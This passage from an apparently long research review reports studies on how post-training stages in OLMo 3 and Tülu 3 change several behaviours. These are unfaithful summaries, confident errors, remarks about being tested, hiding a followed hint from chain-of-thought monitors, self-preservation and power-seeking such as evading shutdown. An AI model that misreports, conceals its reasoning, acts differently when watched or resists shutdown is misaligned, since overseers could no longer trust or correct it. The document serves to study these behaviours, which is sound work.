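Four of the five topics fit the weaker version. Faithfulness fell by more than 20 points on plain facts and misinformation, where the reward model's preference for faithful responses was weak or reversed. It changed little on mathematics and contested questions. Social stereotypes are an important exception because they make up most of the safety topics. Faithfulness fell most on these, by 41 points, even though the reward model preferred the faithful response in 86 percent of pairs.

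The reward model's scores also depend on how the pairs are made. When Zahraei and colleagues replaced the templates with summaries written by models, the average difference on safety topics turned slightly in favor of the unfaithful summaries, though not significantly ($p = 0.49$). They attribute this to writing quality, since real unfaithful summaries are often fluent corrections. If so, DPO could reward misreporting by rewarding good prose, even if no one marked faithful summaries down for their content.

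The proposed mechanism explains OLMo 3 less well. About half of OLMo 3's preference pairs come from delta learning, so no rater could have rejected a summary in those pairs for being harmful. The difference between the two Qwen3 teachers might have affected misreporting the same way it affected sycophancy. In the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse families, the larger model had the larger FaithGap (for Llama, 26.1 pp at 70B and 7.2 pp at 8B). If Qwen3 follows this pattern, training that favors the larger model's responses would push OLMo 3 toward misreporting too. Measuring the FaithGap of the two Qwen3 models would test this, but nobody has published that measurement.

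### Rebuilding the preference pairs

Zahraei and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect. They started again from Tülu 3's released 8B SFT checkpoint and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs. In each pair, the chosen response summarized an opposing document faithfully and the rejected response summarized it unfaithfully. The resulting gap was 10.7 pp, about half the official DPO checkpoint's 21.6 pp. All figures here were measured without a system prompt.

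| Tülu 3 8B | Confirming, faithful (%) | Opposing, faithful (%) | Gap (pp) | Opposing, safety topics only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 94.7 | 88.4 | 6.3 | 86.0 |
| After official DPO | 95.7 | 74.1 | 21.6 | 55.2 |
| After DPO on rebuilt pairs | 97.4 | 86.7 | 10.7 | 85.0 |

After the new DPO run, the model was no more faithful to opposing documents than the SFT checkpoint. The run also replaced the official preference data with a much smaller set of rebuilt pairs. Much of the improvement may therefore come from skipping the official data rather than from rewarding faithful summaries. A run on 1,119 ordinary Tülu 3 pairs would separate the two explanations.

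The experiment shows that DPO doesn't have to produce a large gap, because the retrained model's gap was far smaller than the official checkpoint's. Zahraei and colleagues did not test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so we don't know whether the change made either worse.

### Confident errors across the Tülu 3 checkpoints

A model can also mislead when it isn't working from a document, by confidently giving a wrong answer from memory. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions (their confidence roughly matches their accuracy), and that instruction tuning and training on human feedback worsen calibration.

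Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed the change through all four Tülu 3 8B checkpoints, starting with the base model. They asked 22,267 trivia questions from two public collections, PopQA and TriviaQA, with greedy decoding. Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$
\bar p = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}
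$$

An answer is a confident error if it is wrong and $\bar p$ is at least 0.95. A wrong three-token name with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.93 counts, because $\bar p$ is about 0.963. If the last probability were 0.80, $\bar p$ would be about 0.916 and the answer would not count. Confidence here refers to the token probabilities, not the wording, so a user reading the answer might not notice it. Software that uses these probabilities to pick out doubtful answers for a person to check would miss these errors.

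| Checkpoint | Confident and wrong (%) | Confident and right (%) | Wrong share of confident answers (%) | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28 | 6.49 | 4.2 | 3.63 |
| After SFT | 1.16 | 13.25 | 8.0 | 2.82 |
| After DPO | 2.79 | 21.29 | 11.6 | 2.15 |
| Final (after RLVR) | 3.83 | 24.62 | 13.5 | 1.94 |

Confident errors rose at every stage, by 0.9 pp during SFT, 1.6 pp during DPO and 1.0 pp during RLVR. Confident correct answers rose by many more percentage points, so part of the increase in errors came from the model becoming more confident in general. But the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated here from the published rates, also grew. A confidence of 0.95 was therefore a less reliable sign of a correct answer in the final model than in the base model.

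The first step is the least certain. Huang and colleagues give different counts of confident errors for the Llama 3.1 base model in three tables (23, 38 and 63), so the total increase could be from 14-fold to 37-fold. The discrepancy is small in percentage points, at most 0.2.

The prompt format is a larger concern. Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B, whose base model made 18 confident errors. The instruction-tuned version made 637 in its usual chat format but only 108 with a bare question and answer prompt. They conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but removing the chat format eliminated about 85 percent of the increase in this model, about two thirds in Qwen3-8B and about half in Mistral 7B. The rise during Tülu 3's SFT stage may therefore partly reflect the format, which is less of a concern for the later stages.

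Answer length is unlikely to explain the Tülu 3 results, because answers averaged about three tokens at every stage. Length did distort the results for Zephyr, a family built on Mistral 7B. Its SFT checkpoint answered in longer sentences, and ordinary words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability, so only 13 of its errors counted as confident, compared with 186 for the base model. With the threshold at 0.80, the SFT checkpoint had more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

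### Why RLVR gets part of the blame

Huang and colleagues blame RLVR as well as DPO because confident errors rose from 621 to 852 between the DPO checkpoint and the final model. The increase is significant by McNemar's test even under the least favorable assumption ($p < 0.001$). RLVR produced a smaller net increase in confident answers than DPO did, but errors made up 24 percent of that increase, compared with 17 percent for DPO and 11 percent for SFT.

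First-token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, also fell during RLVR. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the all-or-nothing reward, which discourages the model from spreading probability over several answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes a similar incentive in benchmarks, where "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 10 percent chance of being right then scores better on average by guessing, and a checker that returns only 1 or 0 rewards guessing in the same way during training.

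This explanation is plausible but untested for Tülu 3. Its RLVR data contain no trivia, so the habit of committing to one answer would have to carry over to trivia from other kinds of questions. Repeating RLVR with a small reward for admitting ignorance would test this directly.

For DPO, Huang and colleagues point to the loss. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, then

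$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)
$$

This derivative is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even when nothing the model learned supports the preferred answer. But the derivative shrinks quickly toward zero as the gap grows. With $\beta = 5$, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is 0.38 at a gap of 0.1 and 0.007 at a gap of 1.

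The researchers tested the idea by capping the gap. When they trained Mistral 7B for eight passes over the same preference pairs, the cap reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559. After a single pass, it reduced them by only 2 to 11 percent across four starting models. So unlimited growth of the gap matters in long runs but probably explains little of DPO's effect in short ones.

A comparison on identical data suggests that the training method also matters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with SFT, GRPO or DPO and measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. This happened 87.9 percent of the time after SFT, 80.9 percent after GRPO and 78.5 percent after DPO. The SFT examples covered the tested tasks and included practice in judging answers, an advantage that SFT lacked in Tülu 3. The result therefore doesn't contradict the rise in confident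 errors during Tülu 3's SFT stage.

### Do the two studies conflict?

After RLVR in Tülu 3 8B, the FaithGap fell by 2.9 pp and confident errors rose by 1.0 pp. One stage can have both effects because the tests measure different things. The FaithGap concerns how a model handles a document it is given, while confident errors concern what it recalls without one. A silent inversion often replaces a document's false claim with a true one, as when the document states that 2 + 2 = 5 and the summary gives 4. The summary misreports the document even though the model has the correct fact, whereas a confident error occurs when the model has the fact wrong.

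Across the studies, DPO had the largest effect of any measured stage on both the FaithGap in plain summaries and the rate of confident errors. The two effects may share a cause, because a model that has become more confident in its beliefs may be more likely to override a document that contradicts them. The control results fit this explanation, since the FaithGap stayed near zero on contested questions, where models have no firm belief. Researchers could test the link by asking each Tülu 3 checkpoint plain questions about the claims in the 940 pairs, then checking whether the documents it inverts are the ones whose claims it rejects most confidently.

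## Which stages change what models reveal in their written reasoning?

Sycophancy, misreporting and confident errors appear in a model's final answer. A developer who also reads a Think model's chain of thought may catch problems that aren't visible in the answer, but only if the written reasoning reveals what influenced it. In OLMo 3, post-training changes how often the model writes that a prompt may be a test, and how openly it discloses taking an answer from a planted hint.

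### Why remarks about being tested matter

A model shows verbalized evaluation awareness when it writes in its chain of thought that the prompt may be a test. If a model behaves better when it identifies a prompt as a possible test, benchmark results will overstate its safety in ordinary use.

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026) found signs that longer RLVR makes models more likely to consider in their written reasoning whether they are being tested. The study was run jointly by Goodfire, which researches the inner workings of models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The researchers sampled responses on about 19 benchmarks and used a judge model to flag every chain of thought that considered whether the prompt was a test. The rate of such remarks nearly doubled from OLMo 3 32B Think to OLMo 3.1 32B Think, which differ only in how long RLVR lasted. Overall,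 the judge flagged about 3 to 6 percent of responses, and these refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others.

These figures also limit how much the remarks can distort a safety score. If 6 percent of responses mention a test, and the model refuses 18 percentage points more often in those responses, the average refusal rate rises by about 1 point. During the same extension of RLVR, the model's refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose by 46 points. Even if a third of all responses mentioned a test, the remarks would account for only about 6 of those points. This calculation leaves out any cases where the model suspects a test without writing it down.

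A blatantly harmful prompt is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused, so a higher refusal rate doesn't prove that suspecting a test caused the refusals. Experiments on eight other open-weight reasoning models separated the effect of the suspicion from that of the prompt by editing the chain of thought. A sentence about being evaluated, inserted a third of the way through, barely changed the answers compared with an unrelated remark about the model's own thinking. Such a sentence had more effect at the very start. For example, it made noncommittal answers to political questions 11 points more common. This suggests that models often settle on an answer early and mention the test afterward.

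### A rise, a fall and another rise in OLMo 3

Bharadwaj and Kirk (June 2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, looked for the stages behind the doubling. They gave the 32B Think checkpoints 444 harmful requests from five of the earlier study's benchmarks (100 each from Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA, and 44 from AgentHarm) and sampled eight responses to each request. A response counted as showing eval-awareness if the judge could quote a remark about testing from its chain of thought.

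The remarks were rare during pretraining, appearing in about 1.2 percent of the chains of thought at the last pretraining checkpoint. This figure is rough because the researchers had to use the Think models' prompt format, and only 68 percent of that checkpoint's responses followed it.

The rate was much higher after SFT, although it fell slightly during that stage. It was sharply lower at the DPO checkpoint, then rose again during RLVR. Across ten checkpoints from step 50 to step 2,300, it grew by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on Fortress, which has the most realistic prompts of the five benchmarks and drew the fewest remarks throughout. The rates on the five benchmarks tended to rise and fall together, so the fluctuations probably reflect real differences between checkpoints and not just sampling noise.

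Bharadwaj and Kirk also compared refusals across responses to the same prompt. On Fortress prompts where only some responses mentioned a test, the model refused somewhat more often in those that did. This gap tended to widen during RLVR but varied a lot between checkpoints.

The comparison between stages would be doubtful if different judges had labeled them. A reader of the post found a note in the project's code repository that listed GPT-5 mini as the judge for the SFT, DPO and RLVR responses, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judges for those from the base model and from pretraining. According to the reply, the note came from an older report, and GPT-5 mini labeled every stage in the published results. Even in the older report, GPT-5 mini labeled all three post-training stages, so a change of judge can't explain the fall at DPO or the rise during RLVR.

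A harder problem is that the judge's count mixes suspicion of the user with suspicion of a formal evaluation. One remark in the project's files reads, "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries." That thought could be correct in ordinary use, since a user who probes a chatbot's limits is testing it too. Only suspicion of a formal evaluation suggests that a model might behave differently once released.

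### Why did DPO make the remarks rarer?

The rise at SFT could simply come from the model imitating its training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk took 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data and had the judge label the responses. DeepSeek R1 wrote the SFT responses, and 21 percent of them mention testing.

The preference pairs are more puzzling, because they point to a rise at DPO, not a fall. Eight percent of the chosen responses (written by Qwen3-32B) mention testing, compared with 1.6 percent of the rejected ones (written by Qwen3-0.6B). The log-ratio that Blank and colleagues used to predict sycophancy would be $\ln 5$, or about +1.6, and a positive value forecasts an increase.

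Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the rate fell because even the chosen responses mention testing much less often than the SFT responses did, so the model learned from many responses that don't mention it. This would make sense for SFT, which pulls a model toward the rate in its examples, but a commenter pointed out that DPO doesn't work that way.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose a response consists of nothing but the choice to mention testing or not. Let $q_0$ be the probability of a mention before DPO and $q$ the probability after it. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that contain a mention, and assume that the two responses in a pair are independent. Pairs in which both or neither mention testing teach the model nothing about it. Among the remaining pairs, the ratio of those with the mention in the chosen response to those with it in the rejected one is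 $a(1-b)/\big(b(1-a)\big)$. The DPO loss is then lowest when

$$
\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}\right)^{1/\beta}
$$

With $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.016$, the ratio in brackets is about 5.3. OLMo 3 uses $\beta = 5$, so the odds of a mention grow by a factor of 1.4. A model that mentioned testing 21 percent of the time before DPO would do so 27 percent of the time afterward, even though only 8 percent of the chosen responses do. The rate rises whenever $a$ is larger than $b$, even if both are low.

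Something outside this simplified case must therefore have caused the fall, possibly the rest of the preference data. The 7B Think model's preference set has about 200,000 pairs, according to Karouzos and colleagues, so the prompts that Bharadwaj and Kirk examined make up about 3 percent of it. If the other pairs favor more direct reasoning, training on them could make asides in general rarer, including those about the user's motives.

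Another possibility is that the ratio differs in the tested model's training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk analyzed the 7B datasets but tested 32B checkpoints, for which Ai2 published separate datasets. Labeling the 32B pairs would be an easy check. A stronger test would repeat DPO with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, as Blank and colleagues did for sycophancy. If the remarks still became rarer, the difference between the two teachers could not be the reason.

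Ai2 released only one checkpoint from the DPO stage, so it is also unknown whether the fall was gradual or sudden. Bharadwaj and Kirk said they were trying to reproduce the stage with more checkpoints. For SFT, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* has checkpoints saved every 25 steps from a repeat of the stage's first 100 steps. Researchers can use them to see how early the remarks appear.

### A separate test finds no fall at 32B

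Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured the same behavior with different prompts. They sampled three responses to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. GPT-5.4 scored every response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (strategically adapting to the test). The table gives the share of responses that scored above 0.

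| OLMo 3 Think | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | Final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The two studies agree on SFT and RLVR. At 32B, RLVR raised the share by a factor of 1.6, close to Bharadwaj and Kirk's average. The studies disagree on DPO, where the share fell at 7B but not at 32B, the size Bharadwaj and Kirk tested. The change at 32B was only 14 of 3,000 responses, which could easily be chance, while the fall of 37 responses at 7B is probably more than chance.

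The difference in prompts may explain the disagreement. DeepSeek R1 often mentioned testing in its responses to harmful requests, so SFT may have left the model with an unusually high rate on such requests, which could then fall. On MASK, which measures honesty under pressure, the rate after SFT was low. The scoring also differed, and nearly all the post-trained models' responses that scored above 0 got a 1, meaning weak or ambiguous signs. Heidari and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens, so they would have missed any remark that came later in a long chain of thought.

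Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models' activations (the numbers passed between layers) differ between tests and ordinary use. They used 16 pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether they described the model as talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a direction that should separate the two situations. In all six models they studied, this direction distinguished MASK prompts from real user conversations better than chance, at least in the best layer. The OLMo 3 base models also showed some separation.

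In both sizes of OLMo 3, the direction hardly changed after SFT. The directions for the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 with one another, where 1 means identical. Their similarity to the base model's direction was only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. DPO therefore seems to affect whether the model mentions a test more than whether it can recognize one.

This evidence is indirect. MASK prompts differ from ordinary conversations in topic and style, and the internal signal only weakly predicted which prompts would lead to a remark, with correlations below 0.19. But pushing the activations toward the evaluation side made remarks more common, so the signal has at least some influence on what the model writes.

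Reinforcement learning has also made models other than OLMo mention being tested more often. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a rise during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covers tests of OpenAI's o3, reports that some alignment training at least doubled the rate. The cause is hard to trace in OLMo 3 because Ai2 didn't release the responses the model wrote during RLVR, so outsiders can't check whether those mentioning a test earned higher rewards. One possibility is that the rewards favored refusals, and that mentions of a test became more common because they tend to accompany refusals.

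### Following a planted hint

A chain of thought can also leave out the real reason for an answer. To test for this, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model follows it. Anthropic used this method on reasoning models in 2025.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran such a test on four 32B OLMo 3 checkpoints: the base model, Think-SFT, Think-DPO and the final Think model. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options. Each prompt also contained metadata that listed a wrong letter as the answer and gave a success rate of 73 percent.

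The researchers kept only questions that all four checkpoints answered correctly at least half the time without a hint, so a model that followed the hint was usually giving up a correct answer it could have found without it. They chose the 100 hardest of these questions and sampled 20 responses to each from every checkpoint. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the reasoning referred to the planted answer or relied on it. A response counted as concealed if it gave the planted answer and the judge found no such reference or reliance.

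| Checkpoint | Followed the hint (%) | Concealed it, among followers (%) | Still named the metadata, among concealers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 11 | 78 | – |
| After SFT | 19 | 43 | 48 |
| After DPO | 15 | 57 | 57 |
| Final | 10 | 51 | 76 |

The base model's high concealment rate comes from the format of its responses. In a post about the same experiment, Dhoot reports that about 85 percent of these responses rambled for tens of thousands of characters without engaging with the metadata. Another 9 percent gave the answer before the reasoning, and 6 percent contained no reasoning. A model cannot admit or hide the hint's influence in reasoning it doesn't write. The large fall in concealment from the base model to SFT is therefore weak evidence that SFT made the model more honest.

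After SFT, the model followed the hint most often, and its written reasoning disclosed this most openly. In about half of the responses, the reasoning reached the correct answer, noted that the metadata disagreed, and then switched to the metadata's answer. One such response ends, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why."

After DPO, this open self-doubt disappeared. The model more often reinterpreted the question until the planted answer seemed right, or quietly changed a constant or dropped a minus sign to reach it. Dhoot estimates that reinterpretation occurred in 63 percent of cases and altered math in 42 percent, with some responses showing both. Claude produced these estimates, and Dhoot says they match a manual reading.

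### Did DPO teach the model to hide the hint?

The concealment rate rose from 43 to 57 percent during DPO mainly because the model followed the hint openly less often. The rate covers only responses that followed the hint. Multiplying it by the share of responses that followed the hint gives the share of all responses that followed the hint and concealed it, which was about 8.2 percent after SFT, 8.6 percent after DPO and 5.1 percent in the final model. The share that followed the hint openly fell from 10.8 to 6.5 percent during DPO. These figures are approximate because Dhoot and colleagues corrected the concealment rates for chance.

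On these numbers, DPO mainly reduced how often the model openly followed the hint, and concealed following stayed about as common as before. The change in the transcripts could still be real, since the way the model reaches the planted answer can shift while the overall rate stays the same. The precision of the 14-point rise in concealment is also uncertain, because the rise is based on roughly 380 responses that followed the hint after SFT and 300 after DPO, and responses to the same question tend to be similar.

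Many "concealed" responses still name the metadata, including 76 percent of those from the final model. According to Dhoot, the final model often cites the stated success rate instead of the planted answer, as if drawing a conclusion from background information. Together, the last two columns of the table show that about 22 percent of followers never name the metadata after SFT, 25 percent after DPO and 12 percent in the final model. A monitor looking for any mention of the metadata would therefore miss a smaller share of followers after RLVR than after SFT, although the judge rated the final model as slightly more concealing.

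### Answers with and without reasoning

Dhoot and colleagues also made each checkpoint answer without a chain of thought. The table shows net following, the rate of giving the planted answer with the hint minus the rate without it. Some effects don't exactly match the other columns because of rounding.

| Checkpoint | With reasoning (pp) | Without reasoning (pp) | Effect of reasoning (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
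| Base | 4 | 11 | −8 |
| After SFT | 19 | 30 | −11 |
| After DPO | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| Final | 7 | 19 | −13 |

Reasoning made the model less likely to follow the planted wrong answer at every checkpoint except the one after DPO. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that the reasoning served to justify that answer at the DPO checkpoint and to catch the error at the others.

The table also allows a simpler reading. With reasoning, net following falls steadily over the three post-training stages, from 19 to 11 to 7 points, and DPO doesn't stand out. Without reasoning, it falls from 30 to 9 points at DPO, then rises to 19. So the DPO checkpoint is unusual in how little it followed the hint when it answered immediately, which left little for reasoning to correct. Ai2 trained the Think models to reason before answering, so their immediate answers may be erratic. The transcripts are better evidence of rationalizing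 than this comparison.

### How far the hint results extend

A smaller test on GPQA, with 60 questions and ten responses to each, gave similar results. Hint-following again peaked after SFT, and concealment rose at DPO and stayed fairly high. Both tests used the same model family and a hint that took no effort to use. Dhoot and colleagues left harder hints out of the comparison between stages because some of the OLMo 3 checkpoints couldn't work them out.

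A model may have to write down its calculation to use a harder hint. In the same paper, Dhoot and colleagues tested 11 finished models from six families with hints that gave the wrong answer only after some arithmetic. For most models, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it fell to about the level expected by chance. The changes across OLMo 3's stages may therefore apply mainly to shortcuts that need no written work, and not to misbehavior that takes planning.

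All the hints were wrong, which may make the models look more open than they usually are. In tests of the Claude models and twenty others, models admitted to following a hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. A planted letter is also a milder temptation than a chance to cheat on a coding test.

Measures of honest reasoning can also disagree. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, each of the 18 finished models in the main comparison gave explanations that helped other models predict its decisions in similar cases. An explanation can help predict most of a model's decisions and still omit the hint that decided a particular answer. Among Qwen3 models, explanations written for the user helped prediction more than the chain of thought did.

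## Does reinforcement learning make models more inclined to seek power?

Theorists predicted power-seeking long before anyone could test a language model for it. A system can reach most goals more easily if it stays switched on, has resources and keeps others from interfering, so a system trained to reach goals might pursue these things whatever its final goal is. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because many different final goals lead to the same intermediate (instrumental) ones. Reinforcement learning is the obvious stage to suspect, since it rewards a model for results.

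In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed the idea mathematically. Suppose an agent can either switch off, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and choose one of three other states to remain in. If the four states have different rewards, staying on is the better choice in three quarters of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that keeping more options open tends to be optimal under most such assignments.

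In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting reshuffled rewards tells us little about an agent with one particular set of values. Thorstad also separates two claims that people often confuse: that power would help with many goals, and that agents will pursue it. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank for it, because they care about other things too. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more favorable to the idea that agents will seek power, but concludes that it often doesn't help predict behavior, because in many situations no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. We therefore have to measure whether a given kind of training produces power-seeking.

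### Why comparing finished models isn't enough

In 2025, He and colleagues published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios that Alparslan and colleagues later used on OLMo 3. The scenarios cover six kinds of behavior: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Comparing finished models, He and colleagues reported that those trained directly by reinforcement learning showed these behaviors in more of their answers than those tuned on human feedback. But finished models from different developers also differ in their base models, data and size, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

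Comparing two models can be misleading even when they share a base. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) gave models benchmark results for an AI system in use and a slightly better replacement, then asked whether to switch. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model favored itself both times.

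| Model | Self-preservation rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 41.6 |

The two 30B models share a base model, so the 43-point gap between them could come from the Thinking model's reinforcement learning. But reasoning before the answer could also explain the whole gap, since turning on thinking in the 8B model lowered the rate by 44 points without changing any weights. The models that reason look less inclined to preserve themselves here, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues found.

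### Sixteen checkpoints of one model

Alparslan and colleagues avoided these problems by testing OLMo 3 7B Think at 16 points in its post-training, with the same scenarios and settings each time. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o marked as bad and how often the second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the same label.

| Checkpoint | Bad responses (%) | 95% confidence interval | Judges agree (%) |
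|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 | 75.0 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 64.5 |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2 | 27.6–50.0 | 65.8 |
| Step 75 | 40.8 | 28.9–51.3 | 57.9 |
| Step 100 | 36.8 | 26.3–48.7 | 63.2 |
| Step 125 | 35.5 | 25.0–46.1 | 64.5 |
| Step 175 | 34.2 | 23.7–44.7 | 65.8 |
| Step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 | 55.3 |
| Step 275 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 61.8 |
| Step 350 | 36.8 | 26.3–47.4 | 63.2 |
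| Step 450 | 35.5 | 25.0–46.1 | 64.5 |
| Step 600 | 31.6 | 22.4–43.4 | 69.7 |
| Step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 | 77.6 |
| Step 1050 | 18.4 | 10.5–27.6 | 80.3 |
| Step 1375 | 17.1 | 9.2–25.0 | 82.9 |
| Final | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 | 88.2 |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the rate rises during DPO and early RLVR, then falls. The table supports the later fall better than the early RLVR rise. The rate averages 38.0 percent over the nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450, almost exactly the same as after DPO. Only step 200 stands out, and the checkpoints on either side of it are at 34.2 and 38.2 percent.

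Nearby checkpoints can differ by several bad responses without any lasting trend. The count rose by nine between steps 175 and 200, then fell by six by step 275. Ettinger and colleagues report that the run lasted 1,400 steps, so the final model probably came about 25 steps after step 1375, yet it gave four fewer bad responses. The peak at step 200 is therefore probably a fluctuation. On these figures, RLVR had no clear effect for about the first third of the run and lowered the rate of bad responses after that.

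The fall also looks smaller in the underlying scores. The share of bad responses more than halved between SFT and the final model, but the average score GPT-4o gave fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224. A response counts as bad if it scores 0.5 or more, so the share exaggerates the change if many responses moved from just above 0.5 to just below it.

### The p-values and the 32B model

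The paper gives two sets of p-values for the drop from SFT to the final 7B model. The abstract reports 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, while the body reports 0.009 and 0.02. Both tests are one-sided and can detect only a fall, which is hard to justify because instrumental convergence predicts a rise. Two-sided tests would roughly double the values, to 0.03 and 0.06 using the abstract or 0.018 and 0.04 using the body. A two-sided McNemar's exact test on the same answers gave 0.02, so the drop is reasonably well supported whichever set is correct.

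The evidence is weaker for the 32B Think model, which Alparslan and colleagues tested only after SFT and at the end of training. Its rate of bad answers fell from 35.5 percent (interval 25.0 to 46.1) to 22.4 percent (13.2 to 32.9). Seventeen answers changed from bad to good and seven from good to bad (McNemar's test, $p = 0.06$). Because they didn't test the DPO checkpoint, we can't tell how much of the drop came from RLVR. Testing the public 32B DPO checkpoint and OLMo 3.1 would show whether the 7B pattern holds at the larger size.

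### Gemini marked almost nothing as bad

The table suggests that Gemini marked almost every response as good, so the two judges agreed when GPT-4o also marked a response as good. At ten of the 16 checkpoints, the share of responses GPT-4o marked as bad and the share on which the judges agreed add up to exactly 100 percent. At the other six, the sum is off by at most three responses. Alparslan and colleagues take the 88 percent agreement on the final model as a sign that its responses are easier to classify, but GPT-4o marking most of them as good would also explain it.

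At every checkpoint, the average gap between the two judges' scores is within 0.02 of GPT-4o's own average score, as it would be if Gemini's scores were nearly all zero. Gemini may have applied a much stricter standard, or the software may have collected its scores incorrectly.

In either case, the second judge's labels don't confirm the trajectory. If Gemini's labels are right, the models hardly sought power at any stage, so there is no stage effect to explain. Blind human labels would show which judge is more accurate.

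### Harmful wording and the token limit

Some scenarios use openly harmful language, so the trajectory might reflect changing reactions to tone. Alparslan and colleagues labeled 41 prompts as harmful and 35 as neutral. They also labeled whether each prompt served a social good and whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together, these features explained about 15 percent of the variation in scores. Harmful wording had a small effect, at most about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, raising scores at some checkpoints and lowering them at others.

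A second check removed the pattern in the scores that distinguished harmful prompts from neutral ones. A simple classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 75 percent to 51 percent. The average score at each of the 16 checkpoints didn't change, but this is weak reassurance because the removal can never change the averages if the scores are centered around zero first and the averages added back afterward. Calculating the trajectory separately for harmful and neutral prompts would be a clearer test.

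The limit of 1,024 tokens per response is a more serious problem. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Think models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during RLVR. Many of the RLVR prompts were difficult mathematics and coding problems, which probably need more reasoning than a scenario about running a conference. Even so, the limit may have cut off many test responses before the model finished reasoning, and Alparslan and colleagues didn't report how many reached it.

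Changes in reasoning length could produce a false trend. In the 7B model's RLVR run, responses became slightly shorter at first and then slowly grew. If the later checkpoints also used more tokens before reaching a plan in these scenarios, fewer bad plans would appear within the first 1,024 tokens, and the rate would fall even if the finished answers were no better. Rerunning the test with the 32,768-token limit that Ai2 used in training would settle this, especially if the judge scored the reasoning and the answer separately.

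### Did a constraint on training prevent power-seeking?

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may not encourage open-ended power-seeking because it is a constrained form of optimization. One constraint they mention is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With such a penalty, training maximizes

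$$
\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]
$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. But OLMo 3's RLVR had no such penalty, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the divergence grew gradually during the run. The rate therefore rose in DPO, the stage that limits drift more, and fell in RLVR, which is the reverse of what this explanation would suggest.

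Their other suggestion is more convincing. A program that checks a mathematics answer gives no extra reward for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Each response in OLMo 3's RLVR also earns its reward independently, so staying switched on doesn't help the model earn later rewards. The argument for instrumental convergence concerns agents that benefit from keeping their options open, and this training hardly tests it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where a model acts over many steps and could gain from keeping its access to tools, would be a better test. Training on rewards that a model can earn by cheating, however, can lead to broader misbehavior.

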